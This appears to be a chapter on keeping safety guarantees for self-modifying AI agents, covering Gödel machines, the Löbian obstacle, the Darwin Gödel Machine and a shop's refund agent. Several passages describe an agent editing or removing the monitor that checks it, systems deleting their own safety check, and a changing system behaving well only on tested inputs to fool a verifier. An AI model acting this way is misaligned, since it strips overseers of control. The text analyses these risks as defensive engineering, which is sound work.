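**New weights.** A proof computed from a network's weights no longer applies once further training changes them. The property may still hold, but someone has to run the verifier again to prove it. Occasionally the old proof leaves enough margin to cover the change. Suppose the last layer adds up 100 values between 0 and 1, each multiplied by a weight, and a proof shows that the result is at least 0.3. If retraining changes only these weights, each by at most 0.001, the result moves by at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, so it is still at least 0.2 and therefore positive.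 When earlier layers change too, the possible change in the result grows from layer to layer and can soon exceed the margin.

If the shop changes the prompt, a proof from the weights still holds for every input in the region it covers, because a prompt is an input. A measured failure rate doesn't carry over, because the shop measured it with the old prompt. New tools can weaken the monitor's guarantee. If the shop adds a tool that issues gift vouchers, the monitor's invariant remains true, but it no longer limits how much the agent can give away.

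**Learning in use.** An agent may keep notes about past customers, or its developers may adjust its weights every night. A proof about the weights still holds when the agent adds notes, but it applies for only a day if the weights change nightly. Either kind of learning may change the failure rate, so the results of a month-long test may be out of date by the time it ends. The monitor's proof holds for any model, as long as the agent can't write to the place where the monitor stores s.

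An agent that can edit its own program may be able to edit the monitor that checks its behavior. The operator can put the monitor where the agent has no write access, or require a proof that each edit preserves the guarantee.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the program's own text, the environment and a utility function, which measures expected future success. The machine then works as follows:

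1. The searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a candidate rewrite and a proof. It can add a line to a proof only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording a value from the machine's memory.
2. It looks for a proof that running the rewrite now gives higher utility than continuing to search.
3. When it finds one, it runs the rewrite, which may replace the whole program, including the searcher.

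The Gödel machine rewrites its own code only if the rewrite is worth more than continuing to search, including the chance of finding a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber therefore calls each accepted change globally optimal, given the utility function and consistent axioms.

The proof shows that a rewrite is useful, but a useful rewrite may not be safe. For example, if the refund agent's utility counted only satisfied customers, a rewrite that removed the monitor could be provably useful.

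Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a Gödel machine, because the machine only has to prove which of two options is better. This can be easy, for example when a small one-off effort doubles the speed of part of its proof searcher. The machine must ignore improvements whose benefit it can't prove. But Schmidhuber's optimality theorem applies only once the machine has found a proof, and finding one is especially hard when the new version will also act on proofs.

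### The Löbian obstacle

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The most straightforward version runs into a problem the paper calls the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose agent A performs an action only if it can prove from its axioms T that the action is safe. It wants to hand over to a faster agent B, which follows the same rule with the same axioms. A must first prove that B will act safely:

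1. B performs an action b only if T proves "b is safe".
2. A can't list in advance all the actions B will consider, so it needs a general argument.
3. A therefore has to prove from T, for every action b, "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe".
4. Löb's theorem (1955) states that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.
5. With "b is safe" as φ, T would prove that every action is safe, including the harmful ones. If T is sound, it can't do this, so A can't approve B.

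Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent system of axioms containing basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". If we add "φ is false" to T as an axiom, the enlarged system proves that T doesn't prove φ. But if T doesn't prove φ, adding "φ is false" causes no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must therefore be inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

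This problem differs from the incompleteness of verifiers. In *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, a forum exchange, one participant suggests requiring a safety proof for every modification, even if that means rejecting some safe ones. The reply is that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which hosted workshops on tiling agents, started from this strategy, and that the problem is that agent A can't approve its successor B even if B is a copy of A, not that some safe modifications are rejected.

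There are several partial remedies:

- **Weaker successors.** If A's axioms are T plus the statement that T is sound, A can approve a B that uses only T. B then can't approve an equal successor, so each generation needs weaker axioms than the last. An agent that starts with ten such additions can hand over only ten times in this way.
- **Less authority.** *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests that B should only prove theorems and leave the actions to A. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.
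- **Another logic.** *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about their own reasoning, and offers two logics that avoid this.
- **Probabilities.** Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) likewise considers it plausible that a system that makes revisable estimates could trust itself. But an agent that expects its successor to do well hasn't proved that the successor will never act unsafely.

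### Tests instead of proofs

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proofs with tests. For most changes to an AI system, they consider it impossible in practice to prove that the change is beneficial. For instance, a new testing tool may help one agent and confuse another.

Their system starts with a simple coding agent, built on a language model whose weights stay fixed. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent reads the logs of its test results, proposes an improvement and makes it in a copy of its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. It first attempts ten tasks, and more if it does well.

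After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best.

These are substantial gains, but no single change comes with a guarantee. A modified agent scored lower than its parent twice in the best agent's line of descent on SWE-bench. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to compare agents and 30.7% on the full benchmark, and luck in the selection may explain part of that gap.

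The tests also measured only coding. Zhang and colleagues warn that changes made only to raise a benchmark score could introduce vulnerabilities. They ran every agent in a sandbox with a time limit and saw no harmful behaviour. They also suggest giving each such system a part it can't modify, which evaluates the rest and can stop it.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two other self-modifying systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses a measure based on all of an agent's descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a task. The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change how it selects agents, but according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. If that procedure includes a safety check, the system may be able to remove the check.

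### Whether safety survives the next change

Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can certify that safety will persist while a system modifies itself. The argument models self-modification as a fixed rule Φ that turns any program into its next version. The theorem is that no algorithm determines, for every program, whether Φ leaves its safety status unchanged, provided that two conditions hold:

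- The next version's behaviour depends only on the current version's behaviour, not on its text.
- Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe, while the program that never outputs anything is unsafe and stays unsafe.

The proof is short and correct. Under the first condition, "Φ leaves its safety status unchanged" is a property of behaviour. The silent program has this property and at least one safe program lacks it, so Rice's theorem applies.

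The preprint then goes further and concludes that no algorithm can determine whether the next version will be safe, even if we know that the current one is. Its own example contradicts this. In the example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and Φ produces a version that answers no input except possibly 0. The next version is therefore never safe, so an algorithm that always outputs "no" is always right.

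It also concludes that a system can keep its certificate only if its behaviour has stopped changing. But if the shop installed a new language model every week behind the same monitor, the agent's behaviour would keep changing, and the agent would still obey rules 1 and 2.

The preprint also wrongly states that first-order logic doesn't contain Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Peano arithmetic is a first-order theory. No first-order theory describes the whole numbers so exactly that nothing else fits, but we can still prove facts about them, and the theorem about Φ doesn't depend on this limitation.

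### A gate that demands proofs

The theorem doesn't exclude a system that accepts only changes with a checked proof. Suppose the first version meets the specification, and a new version takes over only if a sound checker accepts a proof that it meets the specification too. Otherwise, the old version keeps running. By induction, every version that runs meets the specification, however many changes follow.

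Neither condition of the theorem has to hold here. The gate never turns a safe program into an unsafe one. The gate also depends on a program's text, because two programs that behave identically may come with different certificates, one valid and one faulty.

Gumbau Mezquita objects to this arrangement on the grounds that repeated certification has no general guarantee of correctness, but a sound checker does provide one. The checker isn't complete, so the gate will refuse some safe changes. The preprint's better objection is that checking takes time, and a new version that starts work before the check ends acts without a certificate. The preprint's remedy is to halt the system during the check, but the shop could keep the old version running until the new one passes.

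The induction also requires that the checker stay the same and that no version can get around it. Löb's theorem prevents the system from proving that a replacement checker with equally strong axioms is sound. The system may still be able to prove that a faster checker accepts only certificates that the old one would accept. This is a claim about two programs, so T doesn't have to prove its own soundness.

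The gate is useful only for changes that somebody can prove correct. These could include new scripts or a faster version of the monitor. If the gate required a proof that a new language model answers customers correctly, no model would pass.

### Supervision by a second general system

Developers might instead use a second AI system to supervise the first. Gumbau Mezquita argues that the supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises, so we would also have to ask whether the supervisor stays reliable as it changes. The same question would apply to a third system that supervised the second.

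This is a fair warning about a language model that judges another language model, particularly if both are regularly updated. But the theorem assumes that every supervisor is Turing-complete and modifies itself. A fixed proof checker doesn't modify itself, and it needn't do everything the supervised system does, because it checks a finished proof rather than predicting behaviour. The monitor for rule 1 likewise needs only one number and a comparison.

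The preprint also proves that a changing system can fool a verifier that tests only finitely many inputs at each stage, because each new version can behave well on the tested inputs and badly on others. This result applies to benchmark tests like those in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Like Agarwal's statistical argument, it does not apply to a verifier that reads the program.

### Upgrading the refund agent's model

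Suppose the shop replaces its language model with a newer one and changes nothing else.

| Guarantee | After the upgrade | What the shop has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rules 1 and 2, enforced by the monitor | Carries over | Confirm that the new model has no other route to the money |
| At most 200 model calls per conversation | Carries over | Recalculate the cost in euros |
| A fixed reply after 23 hours, sent by a timer | Carries over | Nothing |
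| Certificates for existing scripts | Carry over | Nothing, unless the specification or the script's language changes |
| Proof about the small fraud network | Carries over | Run the verifier again only if the shop retrains that network |
| At most 0.1% wrong answers | Lapses | Run 3,000 new trials without a failure |
| Threshold for messages that reveal personal data | Lapses | Collect new violations, at least 19 for a 5% target |
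| Measured share of tasks completed with the gate on | Lapses | Test the new model with the gate on |

Most of the cost comes from the measurements. If a reviewer needs two minutes per conversation, 3,000 conversations take 100 hours. The shop may also fail the test with a good model. Even if the new model makes mistakes in only 0.05% of conversations, half the permitted rate, its chance of a clean result is

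0.9995^3,000 ≈ 22%.

With one failure, the shop can claim only 0.16%, as an earlier section showed, so it needs more trials to support 0.1%.

The shop can't skip this by assuming that a newer model is better. Zhang and colleagues' best SWE-bench agent solved 50.0% of the tasks with the model it had evolved on. With the same code, it solved 33.0% with o3-mini and 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The simple starting agent did no better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (19.0%) than with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20.0%).

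Before switching, the shop can give the new model copies of real requests in a sandbox where `refund` only adds an entry to a list. This tests the first reply well but later ones less well, because the customer's later messages were responses to the old model.

A small edit to the prompt also invalidates the old measurement, and nobody will review 3,000 conversations after every edit. The shop could collect edits and release them once a month, then review a random sample of that month's conversations. If it rents the model, it should also ask the provider for a fixed version. Otherwise the provider could replace the model halfway through the 3,000 trials, and the result would not be valid for either model.
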